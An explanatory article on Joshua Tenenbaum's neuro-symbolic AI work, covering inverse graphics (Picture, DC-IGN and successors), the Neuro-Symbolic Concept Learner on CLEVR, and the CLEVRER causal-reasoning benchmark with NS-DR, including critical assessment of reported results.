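# Joshua Tenenbaum's neuro-symbolic AI: inverse graphics, NS-CL, CLEVRER and DreamCoder

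## Why combine networks with programs, and how vision can run graphics backwards

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He studies how people learn so much from so little data, and his group uses what it learns to build AI systems. Many of these systems are neuro-symbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit symbolic programs. The best-known projects began between 2015 and 2020. Picture and the Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network recover 3D scenes from images. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner learns the meanings of words from pictures and questions, CLEVRER tests causal reasoning about videos, and DreamCoder learns to write programs. Students and colleagues, including Tejas Kulkarni, Jiayuan Mao, Kexin Yi, Chuang Gan, Jiajun Wu and Kevin Ellis, led the work.

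According to the British Academy's *Dr Joshua Tenenbaum FBA*, Tenenbaum is MIT's Whitehead Professor of Computational Cognitive Science. The academy elected him an International Fellow in 2026.

### The argument for three tools

In a talk covered in The Next Web's *Neuro-symbolic AI brings us closer to machines with common sense* (2022), Tenenbaum called for a "three-way interaction between neural, symbolic, and probabilistic modeling". Symbolic languages represent abstract knowledge, such as the fact that one object supports another. Probabilistic inference works backwards from effects to causes, for instance from an image to the objects that produced it, and measures how uncertain the answer is. Neural networks turn raw pixels into a form the other two can use. They also narrow the search, because an image has far too many possible explanations to try them all.

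In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) credits symbols with precision and composition, neural networks with parallelism and gradient-based learning, and probability with rational decisions under uncertainty. Probabilistic programming languages let a researcher combine these strengths in one model. In these languages, one line of code can draw a random value, and another can tie the program's output to observed data.

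Mice and infants cope with the physical world without language or a huge body of training data, so Tenenbaum infers that brains start out with machinery for modelling the world. He would build that machinery first in AI and add language afterwards, an approach he calls "growing up" as opposed to "scaling up". He considers scaling a bet worth pursuing, at least for those with a trillion dollars, but objects that systems which learn only from patterns in data generalize unpredictably and shed little light on how people think.

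The obvious weakness of this approach is that people have to supply the starting knowledge. According to The Next Web, designers have mostly built intuitive physics into the successful neuro-symbolic systems, and nobody has yet worked out how a machine could learn it as a child does. It is therefore useful to check what the designers of each system put in by hand.

Tenenbaum's current project, under the AI2050 fellowship programme, keeps the same three ingredients. Schmidt Sciences' *Josh Tenenbaum* describes the aim as AI that is as broadly useful as today's large language models but "more genuinely intelligent—and intelligible", and able to grasp new concepts from very little data. In the abstract for the Stanford Symbolic Systems Program's *SSP Distinguished Speaker Lecture* (2026), he describes models of the world as "symbolic systems" in some sense, whether a programmer writes them out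 or a network holds them implicitly in its weights, so he does not draw a hard line between symbols and networks.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a camera sees an oval outline on a table, which could be a round plate at a tilt or an oval plate. In this kitchen, nine plates in ten are round and the rest are oval, so the *prior* probabilities, before anyone looks at the image, are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose a round plate at a random tilt produces such an outline 20% of the time, and an oval plate 60% of the time. These figures are the *likelihood*, or how probable the image is under each explanation. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for round and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for oval. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, the *posterior*, or the probability of each explanation given the image. The plate is probably round, even though an oval plate is more likely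 to produce this outline.

A very small programming language can describe both scenes with the operations disc(width), oval(width, height), tilt(shape, angle) and draw(shape). Both draw(tilt(disc(20), 60°)) and draw(oval(20, 10)) produce an outline twice as wide as it is tall. A language like this, whose operations suit one kind of problem, is a *domain-specific language* (DSL). A program in this language that picks the shape, size and angle at random is a *generative model*, a procedure that produces possible images from hidden causes.

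With W for the state of the world and I for the image, the calculation reads:

P(W | I) ∝ P(I | W) × P(W)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". When a graphics engine supplies P(I | W), inferring W from I is naturally called *inverse graphics*, as *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) explains. The same work notes that full inversion is often unnecessary. For example, a system that only has to name the animal in a photograph doesn't need to recover the geometry.

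The idea of treating vision as graphics in reverse is about as old as computer vision. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) traces it to the 1963 "Blocks World" of Larry Roberts, then an MIT graduate student, who argued that recovering shape from an image was the inverse of the graphics problem. MIT News' *Graphics in reverse* explains why the reverse direction is much harder. A renderer is given every light and surface, so it has one answer to compute. But a patch of colour in an image could come from many combinations of light, surface and angle, so a vision system has to compare possible explanations.

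### Picture: a language for describing scenes

In 2013 Tenenbaum's group showed that very short programs could do some of this weighing. *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs*, by Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues, described two probabilistic programs, each under 20 lines long. One read deliberately obscured letters, and the other inferred the shape of a road from car-mounted cameras. But the search changed one random value at a time, which restricted the method to simple scenes with few unknowns.

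Picture was the successor. Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues (2015), in *Picture*, built a general language, an extension of the programming language Julia, in which every vision program has the same four parts:

- The **scene language** describes the scene as code with random choices in it: meshes, textures, lights, a camera.
- The **approximate renderer** turns one set of choices into an image, using standard graphics software such as Blender or OpenGL. It does not have to be photorealistic.
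- The **representation layer** converts both the rendered image and the real one into features. These can be raw pixels, contours, or the internal activations of a neural network.
- The **comparator** scores how well the two sets of features match, with either a likelihood or a plain distance.

The representation layer is important here. Comparing raw pixels would require a near-perfect renderer, since a slightly wrong shadow would count against a correct face. Contours or network features are less sensitive to such errors.

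The face program splits a face into nose, eyes, outline and lips. For each part, it starts from an average shape, taken from a statistical model of laser-scanned faces, and adds 99 learned directions of variation, each weighted by a random coefficient from a bell curve. It does the same for texture, which makes 99 × 4 × 2 = 792 unknowns. Two numbers for the camera and two for the light bring the total to 796. The program then renders the face and compares it with the photograph twice, once by pixels, with a tight tolerance, and once by the features an object-recognition network computes, with a loose tolerance.

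Run without a photograph, the program produces random faces. Run with one, it has to find the settings of 796 numbers that make the photograph probable. Nobody can enumerate those, so Picture *samples*. It starts with some hypothesis S, proposes a changed version S′, renders it, compares the result with the photograph, and then accepts or rejects the change. Leaving out the terms for rendering tolerance and for proposals that add or remove unknowns, the chance of acceptance is:

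min(1, [L′ × P(S′) × q(S′→S)] / [L × P(S) × q(S→S′)])

L and L′ are the likelihoods of the photograph under the old and new hypotheses, P is the prior, and q is the probability of proposing a move in the given direction. If moves in both directions are equally probable, the q terms cancel, and the sampler always accepts an improvement and accepts a hypothesis half as good half of the time. Occasionally accepting a worse hypothesis keeps the search from getting stuck on a mediocre face. In the long run, the sampler visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. It never needs to compute the sum of likelihood times prior over all possible faces, because that sum cancels out of the fraction.

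With 796 coefficients, changing one at a time would be very slow. For faces, Kulkarni and colleagues used elliptical slice moves, which blend the current set of coefficients with a new random set. The result is √(1 − α²) times the current values plus α times the random ones. The squares of the two weights add to one, so the result is still a plausible face under the prior. These moves were far more efficient than the older one-at-a-time moves.

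The bigger gain came from practice on imaginary faces. Before seeing any test image, Picture runs the face program about 100,000 times and stores each face's settings alongside the network features of its rendering. Given a real photograph, it finds the stored faces with the closest features, proposes settings near theirs, and uses the renderer to check the proposal. The inspiration was the Helmholtz machine of 1995, a relative of the "wake-sleep" training in DreamCoder. One proposal in ten came from the stored faces, and the other nine were elliptical slice moves. Across 50 runs of each method, the mixture was faster and more accurate than slice moves alone.

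The evidence for how well the program worked on faces is mostly visual. It produced sensible 3D reconstructions of held-out faces, including ones that did not look straight at the camera, without the facial landmarks that traditional face-fitting methods relied on. The measured comparison is between Picture with and without learned proposals, so it doesn't show how Picture ranks against other face systems.

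The body-pose program was compared with the Deformable Parts Model, a fast 2D pose detector, on around 50 images, many of them of seated people with limbs out of view. Picture fitted an articulated 3D body to the image's contours and located the head, arms and feet with lower average error, a reduction that MIT News put at 50 to 80 percent. Part of the advantage came from the prior, which let knees bend only in natural ways and so helped the program infer the position of legs that the camera could not see. Arms caused most of the failures. The margin should be read with caution, because Kulkarni and colleagues state that they chose the images to highlight the strengths of a graphics model. They also found that using the detector's features to generate proposals, after 500,000 imaginary poses, again made the search faster and more accurate.

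The third program reconstructed objects that could be turned on a lathe, by sampling a random profile and sweeping it around a central axis. To measure accuracy, human designers fitted reference models to the photographs by hand. Picture had lower error in both depth and surface direction than SIRFS, a leading method for recovering shape from shading. This comparison is not quite fair either, as the paper admits. SIRFS assumes little more than smooth surfaces and also has to recover lighting and reflectance, while Picture assumed from the start that the object was lathe-shaped.

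The programs were all under 50 lines long, compared with thousands of lines for conventional systems. Their brevity is impressive, but they relied heavily on other people's earlier work: a face model built from laser scans, a ready-made body mesh, and a graphics engine.

### DC-IGN: learning the renderer

The same year, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) tried removing the hand-written renderer. In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, they trained two connected networks. An encoder compresses a 150 × 150 image into 200 numbers, called the *graphics code*, and a decoder redraws the image from those numbers. The decoder replaces the renderer, and the encoder replaces the slow search with a single pass.

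This is a variational autoencoder, a standard design in which the encoder outputs a range of plausible values for each number in the code instead of a single value. Training minimizes −log P(x | z) + KL(Q(z | x) ‖ P(z)), where x is the image and z is the code. The first term penalizes bad redrawings, and the second penalizes codes that stray far from a simple bell-curve prior.

Left to itself, such a network spreads pose, lighting and identity across all 200 numbers in no readable order. DC-IGN's contribution is a training procedure that prevents this. The researchers reserve one number for the horizontal angle of the face, one for its elevation, one for the direction of the light, and the remaining 197 for everything else, such as identity and expression. They then sort the training images into batches in which only one of these factors varies. For a batch that shows one face turning from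 side to side, training goes like this:

1. The encoder produces a code for every image in the batch.
2. The procedure replaces every number except the horizontal angle with its average over the batch. This is *clamping*.
3. The decoder redraws all the images from the clamped codes. Since only the angle number now differs between them, that number has to account for everything that differs between the images.
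4. The error signal flows back to the encoder through the angle number alone. The other numbers receive a weak push, scaled down by a factor of 100, towards their batch average, so that the encoder learns to give the same face the same identity however it turns.

Batches for angle, elevation, light and identity appear in a ratio of about 1:1:1:10 because the identity part of the code is much larger. The images aren't labelled with their angles, but the batches are sorted by which factor varies, and this gives the network a substantial hint. Ordinary photographs don't come in such batches. The faces here, about 12,000 batches of 20, came from a 3D face model, so the network learned to render by imitating a hand-made renderer.

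The procedure worked on faces. Increasing the angle number rotated a face the network had never seen, and changing the light number moved its shadows. The encoder's estimates tracked the true angles smoothly, except for a jump where the face looks straight ahead; the network seems to have learned to process left and right profiles separately. When the researchers tried to rotate a face by changing the most angle-sensitive number in an identical network trained without the special batches, the results were visibly worse.

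Chairs were harder. The researchers used images of 1,357 chair models in 60 poses each, with about 1,200 models for training and 150 held out. Rotation was the only property given its own number. The mean squared error on held-out chairs was 2.77 × 10⁻⁴ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.017 per pixel. This small error measures only how well the network redraws the view it received. Rotating a chair to a new view is a more interesting test, but the evidence for it consists of example pictures. Some chairs turned smoothly, while others jumped between a few fixed poses, and some new views were wrong. The network also has to guess the parts hidden in the original view, and it gave one chair arms when the image didn't show whether it had any.

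DC-IGN's code is interpretable only in that four groups of its numbers have known meanings. It contains no list of objects and no symbolic program for an executor to run. By the definition above, DC-IGN is an end-to-end network whose training borrows an idea from graphics, not a neuro-symbolic system.

### What came after

The two 2015 systems had complementary weaknesses. Picture needed hand-made models and slow sampling. DC-IGN was fast, but its fixed code of 200 continuous numbers could not naturally represent a scene in which objects appear and disappear, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledged.

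*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) returned to explicit programs and dealt with the shape and number of objects. The system describes a scene as separate objects in a *scene graph*, which records which objects rest on others. If a clamp lies flat on a box, for example, the visible surface of the box helps to determine the clamp's angle. The system learns each object's shape from only five depth images and represents it as a grid of small cubes, each with a probability of being full. A neural network, DenseFusion, first estimates where everything is. The system then corrects the estimate by sampling possible scenes, rendering them and comparing their depths with the observed ones.

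On real photographs, with a tolerance of half a centimetre, 3DP3 placed bowls correctly 93% of the time against 50% for DenseFusion alone, and large clamps 68% against 25%. It did worse on tuna cans (81% against 91%), and with a tolerance of two centimetres there was little difference between the two systems. The gap was wider in artificial scenes built to be difficult. When a sugar box was partly out of the frame, 3DP3 placed it correctly 63% of the time against 0% for DenseFusion. But 3DP3 took about 20 times longer to run, and its model still allowed objects to pass through each other. In the main tests, it was also given the number and types of objects in advance.

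Graphics processors have since eased the speed problem. *Bayes3D* (2023) ran the sampling in parallel on one graphics processor and tracked objects faster than real time. In *GenMatter* (2026), Li, Dasgupta and colleagues dropped fixed object shapes. Their model explains a video as small blobs of matter, grouped into clusters that move together. They showed 150 people patterns of moving dots and asked whether two marked dots belonged to the same object. The model's accuracy closely tracked people's across 27 patterns (r² = 0.86), including those people got wrong, while a neural motion-segmentation system's accuracy showed almost no relation to theirs (0.04). The model also picked out rotating objects whose texture matched the background with 94% accuracy, compared with 87% for the better of two neural systems. On ordinary video it ran at 0.8 frames a second, or 9.8 when it used only one data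 point in 128, with no significant loss of accuracy. But the number of blobs is fixed in advance, so the model still has difficulty with objects that enter or leave the scene.

Researchers outside the group have worked on the counting problem with learned models. In *Compositional Scene Understanding through Inverse Generative Modeling*, Wang, Dauwels and Du (2025) search for the inputs to an image generator that best reproduce a given picture. They could recover the set of objects in scenes with more objects than any training scene.

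*Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, 2026) also returns to a learned renderer, but adds search. It starts from 600 guesses at an object and its viewpoint, renders them through frozen networks, improves them step by step and discards the worst. On photographs of fire hydrants from unfamiliar angles, it scored 18.5 decibels for image fidelity (higher is better), against 15.7 for Splatter Image, a strong single-pass network. Some of that lead comes from depth measurements used to guide the search, but it still scored 17.5 without them. On familiar angles the single-pass network won, 21.5 to 20.6. A search takes about 2.8 minutes, so the system first checks whether an input looks familiar and, if it does, takes the fast route. If one image in ten is unfamiliar, the average time falls to 19 seconds. Like DC-IGN, Infer3D contains no symbolic program, so its results support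 inverting a generative model but don't show whether that model has to be symbolic.

An explicit scene is useful beyond reconstruction because other programs can run on it. In *From pixels to physics*, Wang, Gothoskar and colleagues (2025) infer a posterior over object states from raw visual input and pass the full posterior to a physics simulator. Earlier models of how people predict physical events were usually given exact 3D positions. The new model, which includes visual uncertainty, reproduced both the successes and the error patterns of human participants on Physion, a collection of physical scenarios.

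Writing the programs still takes work. *Thinking in Blender* uses vision-language models to build an executable scene program from a single image in stages, checking it visually as they go. A person can open and edit such a program, whereas popular neural scene formats hide geometry and lighting in learned numbers. Tenenbaum expects coding agents to write Bayesian models more generally. He predicts that within two years, models that used to take weeks to program by hand will take a day or less.

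## The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner: word meanings from pictures and questions

Once inverse graphics has produced a description of a scene, a program can answer questions about it, and a network can learn what words mean from the correct answers. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea in NS-CL, a system that learns words like "red", "cube" and "behind" from pictures that come with questions and answers.

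### The CLEVR test and NS-VQA

NS-CL learns from CLEVR, a test that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed to catch systems that answer correctly without reasoning. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. CLEVR contains 100,000 computer-generated images, each showing three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. It also includes about a million questions such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?"

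Software generated each question by filling in one of 90 templates to make a small program, running the program on the true list of objects to get the answer, and phrasing the program in English. Even "behind" has an exact definition: further along the ground in the direction the camera faces. The software also kept the possible answers to each kind of question about equally common, so that a system gains little by guessing from the wording. People get 92.6% of the questions right and do worst at counting and comparing numbers. Johnson and colleagues warned from the start that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's small world might score well without generalizing to real-world settings.

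The first system from Tenenbaum's group to be evaluated on the test was NS-VQA, which Yi, Wu and colleagues presented in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018). It uses Mask R-CNN, a standard object-detection network, to outline each object and label its shape, colour, size and material. A second network estimates the object's position, and a third translates the question into a program. A Python executor then runs the program on the resulting table of objects.

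NS-VQA scored 99.8%, but it needed a lot of labelling. The vision networks trained on 4,000 images in which every object was labelled with its outline and all its attributes. The question parser started from 270 questions with their correct programs, three for each template. With only 90 programs, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

The labels did not guarantee that the networks learned the right cues, either. In one test, the training cubes came in four colours and the training cylinders in the other four. When Yi and colleagues swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 63.9%, because the vision network had learned to judge shape by colour. The separate parts made this fault easy to find and fix. A shape network that received only grey images brought accuracy back up to 98.4%.

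### How NS-CL answers a question

NS-CL doesn't need attribute labels or example programs. An image might show a sphere with a cube and a cylinder behind it and another cube in front of it, with the question "How many cubes are behind the sphere?"

Mask R-CNN again finds the objects, but this time it only proposes a box around each one. Another network turns each box into a list of numbers, the object's features. This network also processes the whole image, because size and position depend on the surroundings. Nothing yet connects the features with words.

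To find out whether an object is a cube, NS-CL passes its features through a small network for shape, called an *attribute operator*, which outputs a vector. The word "cube" has a learned vector of its own, and the system compares the two:

Pr(object i is a cube) = σ((⟨shape(oᵢ), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

Here oᵢ stands for the object's features and ⟨ , ⟩ for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is 0.5, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a similarity of 0.5 gives σ(3) = 0.95 and a similarity of 0 gives σ(−2) = 0.12. Colour has a separate operator, so red and cube are represented in different spaces. For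 "behind", the system joins the features of two objects and compares the joined features with a vector for that word.

Meanwhile, the parser turns the question into a program in a DSL of 13 operations. It works from the outside in. It chooses the outermost operation, then the operation that supplies its input, and so on, picking a word from the question wherever an operation needs one:

Count(Filter(Cube, Relate(Behind, Filter(Sphere, Scene))))

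The executor runs this from the inside out. It represents a set of objects as a *mask*, a list with one probability per object. The values below are invented, but the operations follow Mao and colleagues' definitions.

| Step | Sphere | Back cube | Front cube | Back cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter(Sphere) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Convert to a single object | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
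| Relate(Behind) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Filter(Cube) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Filter compares an object's current value with the probability that the word fits it, and keeps the smaller. The back cylinder's value drops from 0.8 to 0.1 in the last row because it has only a 0.1 chance of being a cube. Relate needs one object to start from, so the executor first divides each value p by 1 − p and scales the results to add up to one. Then, for every object, it adds up the probabilities that the object is behind each possible starting point, weighted by the scaled results. Nearly all the weight is on the sphere, so the sums are close to the probabilities of being behind the sphere. Count adds up the values in the final mask to get 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which rounds to 1.

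### Training without labels

The soft values matter for training. If the vision network gave the back cube only a 0.4 chance of being a cube, the count would be 0.6 instead of 1. The executor is *differentiable*, so we can calculate how a small change to each weight in the vision network would change the count, and training shifts the weights to raise that 0.4. With hard yes-or-no decisions, the count would be 0 and would stay at 0 after a tiny change to the weights, so the calculation would not show which way to shift them. A single question gives ambiguous feedback, since raising the cylinder's 0.1 would also bring the count closer to 1, but training on other questions about cylinders penalizes that mistake.

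The parser can't learn this way, because a program either contains Count or doesn't. Mao and colleagues train it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The parser samples a program, the executor runs it, and the reward r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The update follows r × ∇ log P(program), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parser's weights. This makes the sampled program more probable when its answer is right and leaves the weights unchanged otherwise.

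Sometimes a wrong program earns the reward by luck. If the same red object is to the left of both a sphere and a cube, a program that searches to the left of the wrong one still finds it. Such a program fails in other scenes, so over many images it becomes less probable than the correct one. Later in training, Mao and colleagues replace sampling with an exhaustive search for programs that give the right answer, and weight each one by the probability the parser already assigns it.

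The two halves depend on each other. A correct program gives wrong answers if the system can't recognize a cube, and answers teach nothing about cubes if the program is wrong. A curriculum in four stages gets around this:

1. Short questions about single objects, such as the colour of the cylinder, teach the words for attributes.
2. Questions about pairs of objects teach relations, while the attribute words stay fixed.
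3. Complex questions train the parser, while the vision part stays fixed.
4. All parts train together.

Scenes in the curriculum also grow from three objects to ten. Without this gradual growth, the vision part did no better than random guessing even on the easiest questions, and joint training failed to converge when question complexity did not increase gradually.

### Results

NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 images with 20 questions each. Mao and colleagues compared it mainly with two other systems, MAC and TbD. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC, an end-to-end network that shifts its attention over the question and the image in a series of steps. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka and colleagues, 2018) introduced TbD, which assembles small neural modules according to a program and passes attention maps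 between them. Mao and colleagues also gave MAC and TbD extra information about objects, either as outlines to guide their attention or as a list of object features in place of the image.

| System | Accuracy, all training images | Accuracy, 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| MAC with object features | 79.5% | 51.2% |
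| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| TbD with object outlines | 99.0% | 55.0% |
| TbD with object features | 84.1% | 52.6% |

The three systems perform about equally well with plenty of data, but NS-CL is far ahead when data is scarce. The size of its lead depends on whether 10% of the data means a tenth of the questions or a tenth of the images. Hudson and Manning report 85.5% for MAC trained on 70,000 randomly chosen questions, a tenth of the total. Those questions would have covered many more images than the tenth that Mao and colleagues allowed. NS-CL's 5,000 images came with 100,000 questions, so it is more data-efficient in images than in questions.

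NS-CL also generalized well to larger scenes and longer questions. After training on scenes with fewer than six objects and on short programs, it scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of any size, compared with 91.9% for TbD. When the researchers held back every purple object and then trained the systems on 100 images that contained one, NS-CL scored 93.9%, 6.1 points higher than TbD.

The results on photographs are weaker. On VQS, a set of natural images with human-written questions, NS-CL only matched MAC and a simple baseline network. An existing grammar parser had to supply the programs. In one example, NS-CL gave the right answer but had picked out a dish instead of the cake the question referred to.

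### What the people behind NS-CL supplied

Mao and colleagues wrote all 13 operations and the executor by hand. They also supplied the list of words that name concepts and labeled each as an attribute value, an attribute or a relation. They sorted the curriculum by the length of the programs that CLEVR's software had used to write the questions, so those programs shaped the training even though the parser never trained on them directly. All this makes it hard to accept the description in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Teaching machines to reason about what they see* (2019), which credited the system with generalizing from minimal data and "no explicit programming".

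The detector also relied on labels, having trained beforehand on 4,000 other CLEVR-style images with a box marked around every object. Together with the 5,000, that makes 9,000 images, equal to about 13% of CLEVR's training set. The vision network had also been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but without this accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

NS-CL had extra help on some of the generalization tests. In the tests with larger scenes and with purple objects, it used a parser already trained on the full dataset, so its success on longer questions doesn't show whether the parser could handle them without that training. TbD had the same advantage, so the comparison is still fair. On the swapped-colours test that NS-VQA had failed, NS-CL scored 98.9%, but with attribute operators that the researchers had pretrained and frozen. When it learned everything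 from the restricted colours, it too confused shape with colour.

Such parsers may not generalize well on their own. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested NS-VQA on familiar phrases in new combinations, such as "the same size as" inside a question with "or". NS-VQA scored above 95% on four kinds of question, but only 33%, 70% and 50% on the three kinds with "and" or "or", below MAC on all three. Training on 36 examples of each kind with their programs brought every score to 100%. When the examples had answers but no programs, one kind stayed at 51% because the random search never found the right program. NS-CL's parser has a different design, but it also relies on a neural network to choose the program.

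Mao and colleagues have a good answer to part of this criticism. They openly say that NS-CL needs less data because people programmed its reasoning. MAC and TbD have to learn from examples how to count, while NS-CL only has to learn what "red" looks like and how to read the question. Their results support this explanation, since giving MAC and TbD object outlines, the kind of information NS-CL gets from its detector, raised their scores by only about one point. The versions with object features are less informative because neither architecture suited that kind of input. So the built-in executor probably explains most of the gap. NS-CL still substitutes human effort for data, which helps only where someone can write down the right operations in advance. CLEVR is an ideal case because its questions began as programs in almost the same language as NS-CL's.

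Training on answers alone may not give words their proper meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system gets the right answers with the wrong concepts. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops every time, and the error appears only when the rule changes. NS-CL seems to have avoided this problem on CLEVR, where it classified objects by colour, shape, size and material with about 99% accuracy, probably because the questions use each word in so many ways. Everyday data is rarely so thorough, as the dish and the cake suggest. Adding a few labels may be an easy remedy. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a medical case study in which a system with labels for 1% of its data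 did better under changed conditions than DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network.

### From colours to robot actions

In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) generalize NS-CL's design. Each concept has parameters, a program and neural networks. "Orange" takes an object x, and its program is filter(x, ORANGE), where ORANGE is a learned vector. "Put left of" takes two objects, x and y. Its program requires that the robot is holding x at the start and that x is left of y at the end, and it calls a learned controller to make the movement. Because the end condition reuses "left of", a word learned from pictures can help define an action.

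The article describes systems that apply the approach to new kinds of data. For video, researchers add a learned model of physics so that a program can predict what would happen if an object were missing. For 3D scenes, new operations handle relations among three objects, as in the lamp to the right of someone facing the chair. One robot system reuses visual concepts learned from images and learns only the movements by trial and error. Another system, FALCON, learns a new concept from one or a few pictures, helped by sentences that relate it to known concepts.

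The article gives few figures of its own. It repeats the 98.9% from a tenth of CLEVR and puts the lead over all baselines at 14%. In the 2019 comparison, the best rival scored 68.4%, 30 points lower. The 14% figure is closer to the 13-point gap with MAC's own 85.5%.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu acknowledge that most of these systems still rely on a DSL written in advance. One way to relax this requirement is to have a large language model write the program and name the concepts. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) does this in Python and asks a vision-language model, InternVL2.5, whether each word fits each object. With no training on CLEVR, the system scored 92.7%. InternVL2.5 alone scored 90.3%, so broad pretraining now replaces most of the CLEVR data that MAC and TbD needed in 2019. The program helped most with counting, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 87.1%, but it lowered accuracy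 on attribute comparisons from 98.6% to 91.9%. Two trained systems in the style of NS-CL still did best, at about 99.6%, though they are limited to concepts like those in their training data.

Switching to a general language like Python makes learning harder, because loops and recursion make it harder to pass errors back through the program, which is how NS-CL learned its concepts. People still design the curriculum, and the systems for images, 3D scenes, video and robots share little of what they learn. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu propose a common library of concepts, in which "close to" would have one core meaning across all these systems.

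## CLEVRER: testing whether a model understands why things happen

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) sets CLEVR's coloured shapes in motion to test whether a system understands why something happened, which a still image can't test because it contains no events. The benchmark, which Tenenbaum co-authored, has 20,000 five-second videos of objects colliding on a tabletop and about 305,000 questions about them. Researchers soon used it to argue over whether such questions require symbolic programs.

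### Four kinds of question

A physics engine produces the motion. Each simulation starts with one moving object, then adds a second on course to hit the first, and adds further objects in the same way. All objects are the same size, and no two in a video share the same colour, material and shape, so "the red metal cube" can refer to only one object. Each simulation lasts seven seconds, but the video shows only the first five, and the last two determine the correct answers to questions about what happens next.

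| Kind | Number | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | How many metal objects are moving when the video ends? | One word |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | Which of these is responsible for the collision between the spheres? | Up to four options |
| Predictive | 14,298 | What will happen next? | Two options |
| Counterfactual | 37,253 | Without the rubber sphere, which event will happen? | Up to four options |

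Nearly three-quarters of the questions are descriptive, so a system's overall average mostly reflects how well it sees.

"Responsible for" needs an exact definition because software computes the correct answers. Yi and colleagues use a *causal graph* of events, which are collisions, entrances and exits. An event counts as a cause of another if it was the previous event involving the same object. Suppose a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder. The first collision is a cause of the second because the sphere is in both. The cube is also responsible for the second collision because it took part in the first, even though it never touched the cylinder. In longer chains, every event that leads to the outcome through the graph counts as responsible, as does every object in those events.

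This is a crude notion of cause. The cube counts as responsible even if it barely grazed the sphere and the sphere would have hit the cylinder anyway. The counterfactual questions test a different notion of cause, based on whether the collision would have happened without the cube.

On all but the descriptive questions, the system judges each option separately, and more than one can be correct. *Per-option* accuracy is the share of options judged correctly, while *per-question* accuracy is the share of questions with every option judged correctly. Guessing gets half the options right on average, but only a quarter of questions with two options and a sixteenth of those with four. A system that judges 82.9% of predictive options correctly would get 0.829 × 0.829 = 68.7% of these two-option questions right if its errors were independent. The scores below are per question unless stated otherwise.

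Existing networks could describe the videos but not explain them. Yi and colleagues adapted one of them, MAC, to video and gave it the outline and attributes of every object. This version, MAC (V+), scored 86.4% on descriptive questions but only 22.3% on explanatory, 42.9% on predictive and 25.1% on counterfactual ones. Without the object information, its counterfactual score was 13.7%, not much better than the 10.3% from random guessing. TVQA+, a leading network for questions about video, did best on predictive questions (48.9%) but scored 4.1% on counterfactual ones. Yi and colleagues concluded that a system needs to represent separate objects and model how they move.

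### NS-DR: erase an object and run the scene again

They built NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning) to try out this combination. It extends the design of NS-VQA with a learned model of physics, and has four parts:

1. The **frame parser**, a Mask R-CNN, finds the objects in each frame and labels their colour, material and shape.
2. The **question parser** translates the question and each option into programs.
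3. The **physics predictor** treats the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and edges between them. Each edge computes the effect of one object on another, and each node adds up the effects that reach it. The network does this twice per frame, so that a push can pass through one object to the next. It then outputs every object's new position and appearance, and whether each pair collides.
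4. The **program executor**, written in Python, runs the programs on the resulting motions and events.

To answer the question "Without the rubber sphere, which event will happen?", the predictor deletes the rubber sphere's node and every edge attached to it. It then runs the scene forward, using each predicted frame as input for the next, to produce a history in which the rubber sphere never existed. If one option is that the cube hits the metal sphere, the executor looks for that collision in the history and answers yes or no. For a predictive question, the predictor keeps all the objects and continues past the end of the video.

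NS-DR scored 88.1% on descriptive questions, 79.6% on explanatory, 68.7% on predictive and 42.2% on counterfactual. The explanatory score is the biggest improvement, but much of it is due to hand-written code. One of the executor's operations returns all the causal ancestors of an event, so the code already contained the benchmark's definition of "responsible for".

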